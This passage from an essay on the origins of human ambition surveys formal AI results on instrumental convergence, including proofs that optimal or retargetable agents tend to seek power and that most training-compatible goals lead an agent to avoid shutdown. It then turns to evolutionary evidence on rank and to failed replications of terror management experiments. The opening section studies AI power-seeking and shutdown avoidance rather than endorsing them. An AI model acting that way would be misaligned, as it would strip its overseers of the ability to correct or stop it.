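An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), deals more directly with conflict. It divides the universe into separate regions. An agent values the final state of some regions and is indifferent to others, and it needs resources to act. Suppose the agent could get more resources out of a region it is indifferent to than it put in, and that the gain would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal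 plan then exploits that region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If enough zeros remain to change elsewhere, the agent destroys all the digits in the region it doesn't care about, except perhaps one, solely for the energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the mathematics is simple, and the conclusion depends on how easily the agent can take the resources.

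No real agent is optimal, so it matters whether the tendency to seek power survives when agents make mistakes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a decision-maker's settings, such as its rewards, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Four of the six possible orders put the 10 on a fruit, so a player that picks the most valuable outcome survives in those four. A player that chose an outcome at random would also survive two times in three. The result fails for a player that can't be redirected, such as one that runs into the ghost whatever its settings.

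If *n* different swaps can each redirect a decision-maker towards the larger set of outcomes, at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner (2022) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show why an agent's ability matters. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so placing rewards elsewhere could not get it to leave. Algorithms that explore better do get out, and changing the rewards can lead them to many different places. The agent must also choose actions for their consequences. Suppose it will die unless it picks one particular action out of five. If rewards are attached to the actions themselves, most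 settings of those rewards lead it to pick one of the other four and die. It tends to stay alive when the rewards are attached to what happens later.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens when training has already narrowed down an agent's goals. They describe an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Everything the agent had experienced was consistent with either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

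They then suppose that an agent enters a situation unlike its training and can either shut down or carry on. Rewards in the new situation had no effect during training, so swapping them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes carrying on best. This is because the agent can collect a reward for shutdown only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If there are *n* suitable states to return to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

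A state is suitable only if the agent is patient enough that its discounted visits to the state add up to more than one. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its visits add up to about 3.9, but with γ = 0.5 they add up to about 0.004, so the argument would not apply. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training gives the agent a goal, that every goal compatible with training is equally likely, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. Philosophers including Gallow and Thorstad doubt that theorems with such assumptions support a general claim about power.

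### Careers, savings and alliances

On this argument, much ordinary human striving is what a calm person with plans would do. An eighteen-year-old who doesn't know whether she will want to be a surgeon, a teacher or a politician at forty has good reason to choose subjects that keep all three possible. Because she is uncertain about her own future goals, the average over reward functions describes her situation quite well, though it may look artificial when applied to machines. A few years later, promotion may appeal to her because a manager controls a budget that could serve whichever project she comes to care about.

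Instrumental reasoning also explains why people turn power down. If someone discovers at thirty that she wants to make pots, a seat on a company's board would distract her from that, even though it would give her more options than a workshop would. If people want power only as a means, they should want broad, flexible power less as their goals become settled, unless those goals require a lot of power.

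Savings are the simplest case. A person with £500 in cash can buy anything that a £500 voucher for one shop would buy, and much else. The cash is at least as good for every goal, so the argument doesn't require counting goals or swapping rewards. Savings also cover needs that their owner can't foresee, such as a broken boiler or a chance to move abroad. Someone who took no comfort in savings would still have reason to save, though some of the experiments on money and death suggest that people may find savings comforting.

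Alliances also fit this argument. Hobbes counted friends as a form of power because they unite their strength, and he thought a reputation for power was itself power because it attracts people who need protection. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates as long as this gains it more than taking resources by force would. That explains why people of roughly equal strength make deals, but it also implies that people should abandon allies who stop being useful, and many people still visit retired colleagues and lend money to friends who can't repay it.

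People may be loyal simply because they care about their friends. Another explanation, consistent with the instrumental view, is that disloyalty can set back a person's own goals. Bostrom argues that an agent may miss out on good deals if its partners don't trust it to keep its word, so it may have reason to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others see that it has done so. Its loyalty would then be sincere, even though it began as a means to other goals.

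Bostrom also observes that people gather far more wealth than their basic needs require, much of it to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Influence is useful for almost anything, and high status can bring help, information and protection, so the instrumental view can explain why somebody with other goals would want both. If people want admiration for its own sake, the instrumental view can explain why they seek the money to win it, but it can't explain where that desire came from.

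## The case that evolution built a drive for rank

Evolutionary psychologists trace the desire for rank to natural selection. Selection could have made people want rank for its own sake only if rank helped them reproduce, those who wanted it were more likely to get it, and the desire was partly heritable. Researchers know most about the link between rank and reproduction.

### Rank and the number of children

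The anthropologists von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine strongly affect family size there. The studies measured men's status by hunting skill, wealth, political influence, or size and strength. On average, men of higher status had more reproductive success, with a correlation of 0.19.

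That relationship is weak, with status accounting for less than 4% of the differences between men. For rank and mating success in other male primates, von Rueden and Jaeggi report a correlation of about 0.66 (0.80 on a transformed scale). They suggest that rank brings less benefit in humans because we depend more on one another for food, because weaker people can join forces against a bully, and because women may have more choice of partner.

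A small reproductive advantage can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose an inherited variant made people want rank more, and its carriers left 1% more descendants each generation than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow by 1% a generation, so the variant would spread from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. Real motives depend on many genes, and nobody has measured the advantage in this case, so the example shows only that a weak link between rank and reproduction could have been enough to spread a drive for rank.

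The table gives von Rueden and Jaeggi's estimates for societies with and without polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number means higher-status men did better.

| Measure of success | Polygyny present | Polygyny absent |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives or affairs | 0.20 | 0.13 |
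| Children's survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, productivity or spacing of births | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status seems to have increased the number of children men fathered much more than it improved those children's survival. Higher-status men also had more surviving children in monogamous societies, though the link was about a third weaker there.

The results for foragers matter most, because humans lived by hunting and gathering for more than 90% of their history. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found nearly the same relationship between rank and reproductive success among foragers (0.18), people who grow crops in gardens (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18), even though many foraging groups decide by consensus and resist anybody who tries to give orders. The figure for herders was higher, at 0.29, but it rests on only 15 results. If rank had begun to improve reproductive success only when people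 took up farming, selection would have had only about 10,000 years to act on it.

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* found that across 90 human populations, reproductive inequality among men hardly varied with how people got their food. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka, foragers in Central Africa, men who were more popular in gift-giving games were more likely to have more than one wife. A man can apparently gain from others' good opinion even where nobody has much property to compete over.

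These studies show that having rank helps men reproduce, but not that wanting it does. Several measured height or hunting skill, and a healthy man might be tall, hunt well and have many children without caring about status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi count the desire for status among the traits that selection could have favoured. That is plausible, since people who try to rise probably succeed more often than people who don't, but none of the 288 results tests it. The results also cover only men. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of research among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, describes women's competition for status as less overt than men's but equally important.

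The route to rank varies widely from place to place. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but warriors among the Waorani, another group of Amazonian gardeners, did not. Across the whole sample, strength, hunting, wealth and political influence predicted reproductive success about equally well. An inherited love of fighting would therefore have helped some men and hurt others. A desire for whatever the neighbours respect would have been useful almost everywhere, and it would help explain why people now compete over cattle in one country and academic citations in another.

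### Why people admire the skilled

Force explains much of the rank order in other primates, but humans also defer to people who could not hurt them. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain this by the human habit of learning from others. Someone learning to make a bow will do better by copying the best bowmaker in camp than the nearest one. Much of the skill is in small movements that are hard to see from a distance, so the learner needs to spend a lot of time close by. The learner can give the bowmaker a reason to allow this by bringing food, running errands and laughing at the bowmaker's jokes.

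Henrich and Gil-White argue that selection favoured people who identified successful people to copy and sought their favour. A newcomer learning to make bows, for example, could then choose whom to copy by seeing who drew a crowd, without judging every bow. On this account, prestige first arose because it benefited followers. To explain why people *want* prestige, one has to add that the bowmaker benefited too, by getting meat, help and allies from the crowd. Selection could then have favoured enjoying the position.

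The account also implies that people will move closer to those who rank high through prestige, ask them questions and imitate even their small habits in order to learn from them, but will avoid those who rank high through dominance because they are dangerous.

Among Tsimane men, dominance and prestige also bring somewhat different rewards. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* measured dominance as the ability to win a fight. Dominance and prestige were both associated with more children within marriage and more affairs. Only prestige was associated with lower child mortality and with having a wife who had started having children young. High-status men did not receive more food, but they had lower cortisol, a stress hormone, and fewer respiratory illnesses. These findings come from one society, and good health may help men win respect as well as result from it. Still, if dominance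 and prestige brought different benefits, selection may have produced a separate desire for each.

### Why want a useful thing for its own sake?

If rank was useful only as a means to other things, it may seem odd that evolution didn't leave people to work out its value for themselves. In *Social status part 2/2*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the origins of human motives, compares two ways people avoid danger. They stay back from cliffs partly because they know what a fall would do to them and partly because looking over the edge makes them anxious. Sometimes only one of these mechanisms is at work. Adults avoid playing with loaded guns because they know the danger, since guns are too recent for people to have evolved a fear of them. Many people are too afraid to touch a large spider even when they know it is harmless.

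An ideal planner would need no fear of heights, because it would approach an edge only when it had good reason to. Humans plan less reliably, especially when they are young. Byrnes points out that people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves through carelessness, even when they know the injury will harm them later. Finding burns unbearable protects people better than knowing that burns are bad. Similarly, a teenager who had to calculate the long-term value of being liked might never make the effort, while one who loves being liked will make it every day. This drive also makes people want approval when it does them no good, but Byrnes thinks the benefits outweighed that drawback for our ancestors.

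He doubts, however, that humans have an innate drive to lead. Leading is attractive even without one, because the person who decides where the group eats gets the food they like. He proposes instead that people have one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and that each tends to put them in a position to lead.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketches how a brain could produce the wish for admiration without any inborn concept of status. Suppose people feel good when they sense that someone else is pleased, and the feeling is stronger when they are alert. Eye contact makes people alert, and it also happens when the other person is thinking about them. The reward would therefore be strongest when someone looks at them and is pleased, so they would learn to seek occasions when others are pleased *with them*. Byrnes adds that the effect depends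 on how much the other person matters to them. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

The drive to feel feared would work in a similar way, except that the rewarding signal would be another's submission, as when a rat rolls onto its back. An animal that enjoyed this signal would tend to get first choice of food and mates without fighting. Byrnes suggests that two separate drives would explain why some people with little interest in being liked, including some sociopaths, still want to dominate. He presents all of this as a sketch that may be wrong, and its brain circuits are hypothetical. The sketch is appealing mainly because it connects something as abstract as a reputation to simple signals, such as eye contact, that genes could plausibly equip a brain to detect.

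*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on an online forum, argues that people pursue status in the abstract. The post contrasts this with male sexual desire. Many men are attracted to visible features that were associated with fertility in the past, and learning that a woman is infertile does not make those features less attractive. No such list of features would describe status. People seek it on websites where nobody's face is visible, and they follow decades-long career plans in professions that did not exist a few centuries ago.

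Critics of the post replied that "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to want, which would make it unsurprising that they want it. One said that learning that grooming marks status in some primates had not made him want more grooming. This is a good objection to the claim that evolution hit a precise target, but a weaker one to the idea of an evolved drive, which requires only that people like being valued by those who matter to them. Byrnes's account would also explain the websites, because a reward that people first learn face to face could carry over to similar situations.

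### Whether a taste for open options would be enough

In an online exchange with Byrnes, another writer on AI proposed a much simpler origin for status-seeking. On this view, people are born curious and with a general drive for empowerment, which means they like situations from which they could bring about many different outcomes. Children soon discover that popular people get their way and that money buys almost anything, so they come to want popularity and money. The same drive would explain why children play and why people quickly learn unfamiliar games, which a specific drive for status would not explain.

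The writer also applied this to death. Babies have no concept of dying, but a child who generally likes to keep options open will see death as a disaster after learning what it is, because a dead person can't do anything. Byrnes agreed that people probably learn to avoid death this way, and said that the innate part is an aversion to pain and injury. If that is right, people fear death because they already want power, which is the reverse of the order in terror management theory.

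This proposal is closer to the instrumental argument than Byrnes's, but it still relies on evolution. Selection would have made power itself a final goal, and each person would learn to value rank as a means to it.

Byrnes replied that some social motives are too specific and too self-destructive to have come from a general drive to keep options open. People who want revenge desire it intensely, and some pursue it even though it ruins everything else they care about and leaves them with fewer options. He also observed that sociopaths, autistic people and everyone else differ greatly in their social motives, yet people in all these groups can be competent and achieve difficult goals. If the wish for status were only a general drive for power applied to social life, we would expect people who cared little about status to lack drive in other areas too.

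His opponent answered that revenge comes from planning while angry, so an innate capacity for anger is enough to explain it. That seems right, but it concedes that at least one social emotion is innate and leaves open how many others are. Someone who longs for an honorary title that takes up their weekends and gives them no say in anything is harder to explain by the general drive. The longing could still be a habit left over from times when rank did bring influence. Adults have had decades to form such habits, so creatures that have had less time to learn, or are less able to, provide better evidence.

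### Rank without an idea of death

Hens, baboons and wasps all form dominance orders, and nobody thinks wasps do so because they fear death. When several female paper wasps start a nest together, they fight, and the winner usually goes on to lay most of the eggs.

As with toddlers, a dominance order among animals does not by itself show that they want rank. Laboratory mice provide more direct evidence of a motive. Male mice will learn to poke a target with their noses for a chance to attack an intruder, even though winning earns them no food. They may be defending territory rather than seeking rank, but they evidently find the contest itself rewarding.

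Terror management theory could apply to other animals only if they knew that they would die. Many species treat their dead in special ways, but animals can do this without understanding death. Ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, and the biologist Edward O. Wilson found that they would do the same to live ants if he dabbed them with a chemical that dead ants give off. Chimpanzee behavior is harder to interpret. Mothers have carried dead infants for weeks, and observers disagree about whether such a mother is grieving or has not grasped that the infant won't recover. Some apes and elephants may well learn that a dead companion will not move again, but nobody has good evidence that any nonhuman animal knows that all animals die, including itself.

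Rank therefore matters to many animals that cannot fear death in the way the theory describes. The simplest explanation for the human drive for rank is that we inherited it from our ancestors. But rank brings humans little benefit, which is a reason for caution. If our ancestors spent a very long time ganging up on bullies, the drive for dominance may have weakened while a newer desire for prestige grew, and baboon behaviour would be weak evidence about human ambition.

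Human infants notice rank early. Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed them cartoons in which a large block and a small block, each with eyes and a mouth, blocked each other's way. From about ten months, infants looked longer when the large block gave way to the small one, which is how infants usually respond to something unexpected. In later experiments by Ashley Thomas and colleagues, toddlers aged about two preferred a puppet that another puppet had made way for, but not one that had knocked the other down to get past. So before they can say much about rank, children expect the larger of two rivals to win and distinguish willing deference from force.

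Two-year-olds also form dominance orders of their own, which suggests that they want rank as well as recognise it. Most children don't understand that death is final and universal until years later. If understanding death greatly strengthens the desire for rank, children should start to compete noticeably harder at about the time they come to understand it. A researcher could test this by comparing children of the same age who do and do not yet understand death. Comparing younger with older children would not be enough, because many children also start school around that time and have many new rivals there.

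### Orangutans and elephants

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun claimed that orangutans show no domination and took this as a sign that instrumental goals are weak. The claim is only half true. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had acknowledged that male orangutans sometimes fight over females in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the Scientific American article that set off the debate. Primatologists would put it more strongly. Fully developed males, which have broad cheek pads and make booming calls, rarely tolerate one another at close quarters. Other adult males stay smaller and without cheek pads for years, and they generally keep clear of the large ones. Orangutans spend much of their lives alone, but the males do have dominance relations.

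LeCun and Zador also describe Asian elephants. Females live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. This is a reasonable inference, since male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, and it counts against the idea that intelligence alone produces a desire to dominate. But according to the instrumental argument, a capable agent will seek power where power would serve its goals. In both species, the animals that fight for dominance are the ones that gain mates by it, as we would expect if the argument were right.

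An evolved drive would produce the same pattern, because selection would favour a love of dominance in whichever sex benefited from it. Hormones give some reason to prefer this explanation. Bull elephants periodically enter a state called musth, in which their testosterone rises steeply and they become far more aggressive. If an animal fought only because it had worked out the benefits, it would not need a hormone to make it want to fight.

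None of this shows that instrumental goals are weak in general. Orangutans can plan to some extent, since they have kept tools that they would need only hours later, but a scheme to control other orangutans for years would require much more foresight. Their failure to attempt one is therefore weak evidence about how an agent with that foresight would behave. In people, a goal that rests on reasoning alone can be very strong, such as a parent's wish to keep a loaded gun away from a toddler.

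In a 2026 interview reported by ThePrint, LeCun said that humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, not because they are intelligent. This version of his view fits the evidence better than his earlier one and is close to the evolutionary account, although craving prestige and desiring domination may well be separate motives.

### What the animals leave unexplained

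Terror management theorists can accept nearly all of this. Becker thought that the self-absorption behind heroism went back to organisms that had no idea of death. But they reply that human striving is symbolic and goes far beyond rank in a troop. A baboon's rank matters only among the baboons around it, whereas people also compete with the dead for a place in history. People give up comfort, rank and sometimes their lives for a nation or a faith that will continue without them. A coal miner can feel that his life has counted although he never outranked anybody. An inherited desire for high rank does not obviously explain any of this. In their view, the fear of death redirected an older motive toward whatever seems able to last.

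The reply is stronger on lasting significance than on symbols. A four-year-old can be very proud of a gold star on a nursery wall chart, which is as symbolic as a medal, and may not yet know that everyone dies. Byrnes's account also allows for striving without an audience. If being admired is rewarding, imagining being admired may be faintly rewarding too, and he thinks people do this all day, often without noticing. A novelist working alone could be encouraged by the thought of readers not yet born.

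A drive for rank explains sacrifice less easily, because a person who dies for a cause will never enjoy the admiration. Evolutionary theorists can reply that people who give their lives for a group often die beside friends whose opinion matters intensely to them at that moment. Some of them also doubt that selection would have favoured a mind that calms its own fear of death, since fear keeps animals alive. Terror management theorists would answer that many people care about what happens after their death even when nobody will ever connect it with them. A doctor may be glad, for example, that her checklist stays in use on wards where no one knows her name, and neither a love of admiration nor a love of being feared explains that very well.

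## Do reminders of death change what people do?

Much of the support for terror management theory comes from small experiments in which researchers remind only some of the participants of death. A widely cited 2010 review put the average effect of the reminder at roughly 0.8 standard deviations. If that were right, a random person from the reminded group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the reminder did nothing. An effect that large should be easy to replicate. Several teams have since tried, often with far more participants than the original studies had. Most also preregistered their studies, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

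### Twenty-one labs and two essays

In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American labs repeated a 1994 experiment that reported worldview defence in its standard form. In the original, people who imagined their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than people who imagined watching television did.

The team wanted to find out whether replications fail because the labs running them lack expertise, so they chose a finding that they expected to hold up. About half of the labs, selected at random, had to design the experiment from the published description without expert help. The other labs followed a procedure that the team had developed with several of the original researchers, which included informal tips missing from the published article.

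Among more than 2,200 participants, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the death group would show a stronger preference than one from the comparison group about 52% of the time. Neither half of the labs found a convincing effect, so the project could not show whether expert advice helps.

The timing may have affected the results. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors said that they would not run the study then. Americans may have had unusual feelings that year about essays praising or criticising their country. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. That would help to defend the 1994 result, but it would give less support to the theory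 as an account of ambition, because people seek promotion in other political climates too.

### Which participants should count

In 2020 Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (one of the theory's founders) objected that the team had not followed its own plan. They read the preregistration as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per lab. Among the labs that met this minimum, they found a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time.

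If their reading is correct, the team should have kept to its plan. But the minimum sample size has little to do with whether the effect exists. A lab with 60 participants gives a noisier estimate than a lab with 100, but not a systematically lower one, and the usual methods of combining labs' results already give noisier estimates less weight.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tried all the defensible choices instead of arguing for one. They varied the minimum lab size, whether to include labs that had no expert advice, and whether to include data collected before the team posted its preregistration. They also varied which participants to count, because the original researchers had suggested that the effect might appear only among white people born in the United States, or only among those of them who also identified strongly with the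 country. These choices produced 45 datasets.

For each set they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 to 1 for no effect means the data were ten times as probable if the reminder did nothing as if it had the same positive effect in every lab. The table gives their results for five of the sets.

| Data included | People | Labs | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Support for no effect |
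|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis by the Many Labs 4 team | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.35 to 1 |
| Chatard's selection, everyone | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.16 to 1 |
| Chatard's selection, white and US-born | 378 | 7 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.95 to 1 |
| Chatard's selection, white, US-born and strongly American in identity | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 to 1 |
| Everyone with usable data | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.33 to 1 |

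The estimate rises as Chatard's selection narrows, as the theory's supporters would expect. But the interval also widens, because the strictest version keeps only about a tenth of the participants. A ratio of 0.79 to 1 is close to even, and Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude that there are too few participants to settle the matter.

Of the 45 sets, 43 gave evidence against the effect, and the other two favoured it by only 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. Comparing the sets checks whether the answer depends on one questionable choice, but they share most of their participants, so they don't count as 45 separate experiments. The results also gave no sign that the effect varied between labs. If the experiment worked only when run by people who knew how to run it, some labs should have found a clear effect while others found nothing.

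### Other attempts

Sætrevik and Sjåstad failed to find the effect in a preregistered study that used both traditional outcomes and new ones they hoped would reveal how it worked. Schindler and colleagues (2021) did not find the predicted pattern of worldview defence either. Theirs was a registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results, so that null results are published too. Treger and colleagues (2023) reported a set of failed replications. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which people reminded of death had given higher ratings to an essay that described humans as distinct from animals, and found no such preference.

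These studies mostly measured what people thought of an essay or its writer. Supporters of the theory can answer that a reminder of death makes people follow whatever social norm is on their mind, so experiments that don't control which norm that is will often find no effect. If so, a reminder should increase ambition for power only where people admire such ambition.

Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues combined 64 results from experiments that varied both a reminder of death and a social norm in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?* On average, the two interacted as predicted, with an effect of 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.41). But their checks suggested that null results were missing from the literature, or that researchers had chosen analyses that gave the results they wanted. The true effect is therefore probably smaller, and these experiments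 do not outweigh the failures of the preregistered ones.

### Whether the writing task brings death to mind

A reminder of death could fail because people do not respond to thoughts of death or because the writing task barely produces such thoughts. Rife et al. tested the second possibility with about 3,400 students at 22 labs in 11 countries. Each student wrote about death or about dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, while the other half first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it.

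Some students made five words from a jumble of letters. The others did the more usual task of filling in missing letters in 25 words, six of which could be completed to make death-related words. On the fill-in task, students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain (95% interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six people. With the jumbled letters, the difference was only 0.06 words.

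So the writing task works, though weakly. Terror management theorists expect thoughts of death to rebound after a few minutes of distraction, once people stop suppressing them, and a 2015 meta-analysis also concluded that longer delays made death-related words come to mind more readily. But Rife et al. found that students who had written about death completed 0.2 fewer death-related words if they had read the hotel article first. If the groups were equal in size, the increase that remained after the delay was only about 0.07 words, even though the theory expects the thoughts to be strongest then.

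This could help explain the failed replications, since most experimenters may have measured their outcomes after the thoughts had faded. Rife et al. suggest that future studies drop the delay. But this explanation would make the older successes harder to understand, because many of those experiments also included a delay, and in some of them the effect appeared only after it.

Rife et al. also offer a more mundane interpretation. Writing about almost any subject makes related words easier to think of. People who have just described a beach holiday will presumably be quicker to complete a word as *sand*, but that would not be evidence of a psychological defense. To show that death is special, researchers would have to find that thoughts of it behave differently from other thoughts. Suppression followed by rebound would have been one such difference, but it did not appear.

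Two replies have appeared in the same journal. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* calls suppression and rebound a post hoc assumption, which researchers adopted because their effects tended to appear after a delay. It adds that ignoring the contradiction "trends toward degenerative science", meaning science that protects a theory instead of testing it.

*Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight* accepts the pattern but argues that projects of this kind reveal little about whether an original study was sound. They are more useful for showing how wide a range of responses a procedure can produce. Here the range was narrow. Only 76 of the 329 students who wrote about death and went straight to the jumbled letters made any death-related word. If worldview defence begins only when thoughts of death are fairly strong, most participants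 in experiments like these may never reach that point, though a stronger reminder might still trigger it.

The labs collected their data over about a year from spring 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rife et al. think their figures may be too high, because the pandemic should have made death easier to bring to mind. The figures could also be too low, since students who had been reading about deaths every day might have reacted less to another reminder. All the participants were students, as in many of the older experiments.

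### What several hundred studies add up to

A team that repeats only a few experiments can be criticized for picking the wrong ones. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reviewing 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Its co-authors include Steven Heine, who also co-wrote the 1999 study in which thoughts of death made advertisements for luxury goods more appealing.

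Their main problem was publication bias. The average experiment had about 28 people in each group, so a difference counted as statistically significant only if it reached about 0.54 standard deviations. Suppose the true effect was 0.17. Most experiments would miss it, and if journals accepted only those that found it, every published effect would be at least three times the true size. Averaging hundreds of these results would not correct the exaggeration.

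Different statistical corrections for missing studies produced conflicting estimates here. One method checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, then extrapolates to a perfectly precise study. It produced an estimate of −0.11 standard deviations, a small effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Another method estimates how often researchers leave non-significant results unpublished and adjusts for those missing results. It produced an estimate of 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about .18 between receiving the reminder and responding as predicted.

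Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies had detected real effects, but that most were too small and many individual results could be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of .18 and follow expert guidance strictly, and suggested about 200 people per group. If the effect is 0.36 standard deviations, an experiment with 28 people per group has roughly a one in four chance of a significant result, and one with 200 per group has about a 95% chance. Statisticians call this chance the study's "statistical power".

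Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, judges the same evidence much more harshly. His method, called z-curve, examines the z-scores of significant results. A z-score measures how strong the evidence is, and any score above 1.96 is significant. If most studies had an 80% chance of finding a significant result, their scores would cluster around 2.8. In the research on death reminders, the scores cluster just above 1.96 and then drop off steeply. We would expect this pattern if researchers had run many weak studies and reported the ones that reached significance.

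Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, estimate that the average study, including unpublished ones, had only an 8% chance of a significant result, with an interval from 5% to 17%. Studies of a nonexistent effect would still reach significance 5% of the time. Because the interval includes 5%, they cannot rule out that all of the more than 800 significant results are false positives.

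They also give a less bleak estimate, that about 19% of the significant studies would succeed again if the original researchers repeated them exactly with new participants (interval 12% to 25%). That rate is low but better than chance, so at least some of the studies probably detected a real effect. Both estimates assume that researchers hid their null results but did not otherwise manipulate the analysis to reach significance.

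Schimmack's *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on the Replicability-Index blog, goes further and finds no credible evidence for any of the hypotheses that the studies tested. This finding concerns the quality of the evidence and does not prove that the effects are absent. Schimmack accepts that the analysis cannot show that most of the results are false. He also identifies 15 studies with z-scores above 6, which are too strong to be due to chance, though calculation errors or fraud could have produced them. Those 15 would be sensible studies to replicate first.

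The methods may disagree simply because they were applied to different data. Schimmack reported in Replicability-Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) that Chen and colleagues had used one set of numbers to estimate the size of the effect and another for z-curve. When he applied all the methods to the same set, most of the disagreement went away.

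Replicability-Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* attributes the difference between the two sets of numbers to a coding error. Psychologists often report a comparison of two groups as a *t* value or an *F* value, and *F* is the square of *t*. According to Schimmack, the file of effect sizes treated *F* values as *t* values. In an experiment with 28 people per group and an *F* of 4.84, the correct *t* is 2.2, which implies an effect of 0.59 standard deviations. Entering 4.84 as *t* would turn this into 1.29. Schimmack obtained an average effect of 0.12 with one method and 0.17 with another from the other set of numbers, less than half of the 0.36 that Chen and colleagues had recommended.

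Other researchers can check this claim, because Chen and colleagues made their data public. If it is correct and the true effect is 0.17, a study that follows the advice to recruit 200 people per group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would require more than 500 people per group. In Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False*, Schimmack gives a higher estimate, a median of 0.34 after correcting for publication bias. But he calculated it from the effect sizes that he calls miscoded in the other post, so it deserves less weight.

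The highest of these corrected averages puts the effect of a death reminder at less than half of what the 2010 review reported, and the lower ones are too small for a typical experiment to detect. An average can hide a few strong effects among many weak ones, but nobody can yet reliably tell which experiments those would be.

### How much this weakens the evidence on status and power

The experiments on money, luxury and fame came from the same period and used the same methods. The study of luxury advertisements had 74 participants, or about 37 in each group if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, the gap between them had to reach about 0.46 standard deviations to be significant, and the gap for the Rolex was 0.48. A study of this size would detect a true effect of 0.36 about one time in three, and a true effect of 0.17 about one time in nine. The result may be right, but selective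 publication also tends to produce barely significant results from small studies.

Many Labs 4 and Rife et al. are only indirect evidence about Belmi and Pfeffer's finding that men who had written about death reported more interest in acquiring power, because neither measured the desire for power. The best general guide is the estimate that about one in five significant results in this literature would recur if the experiment were repeated exactly. That estimate is an average over very different experiments, so a particular result could be much more or much less likely to recur.

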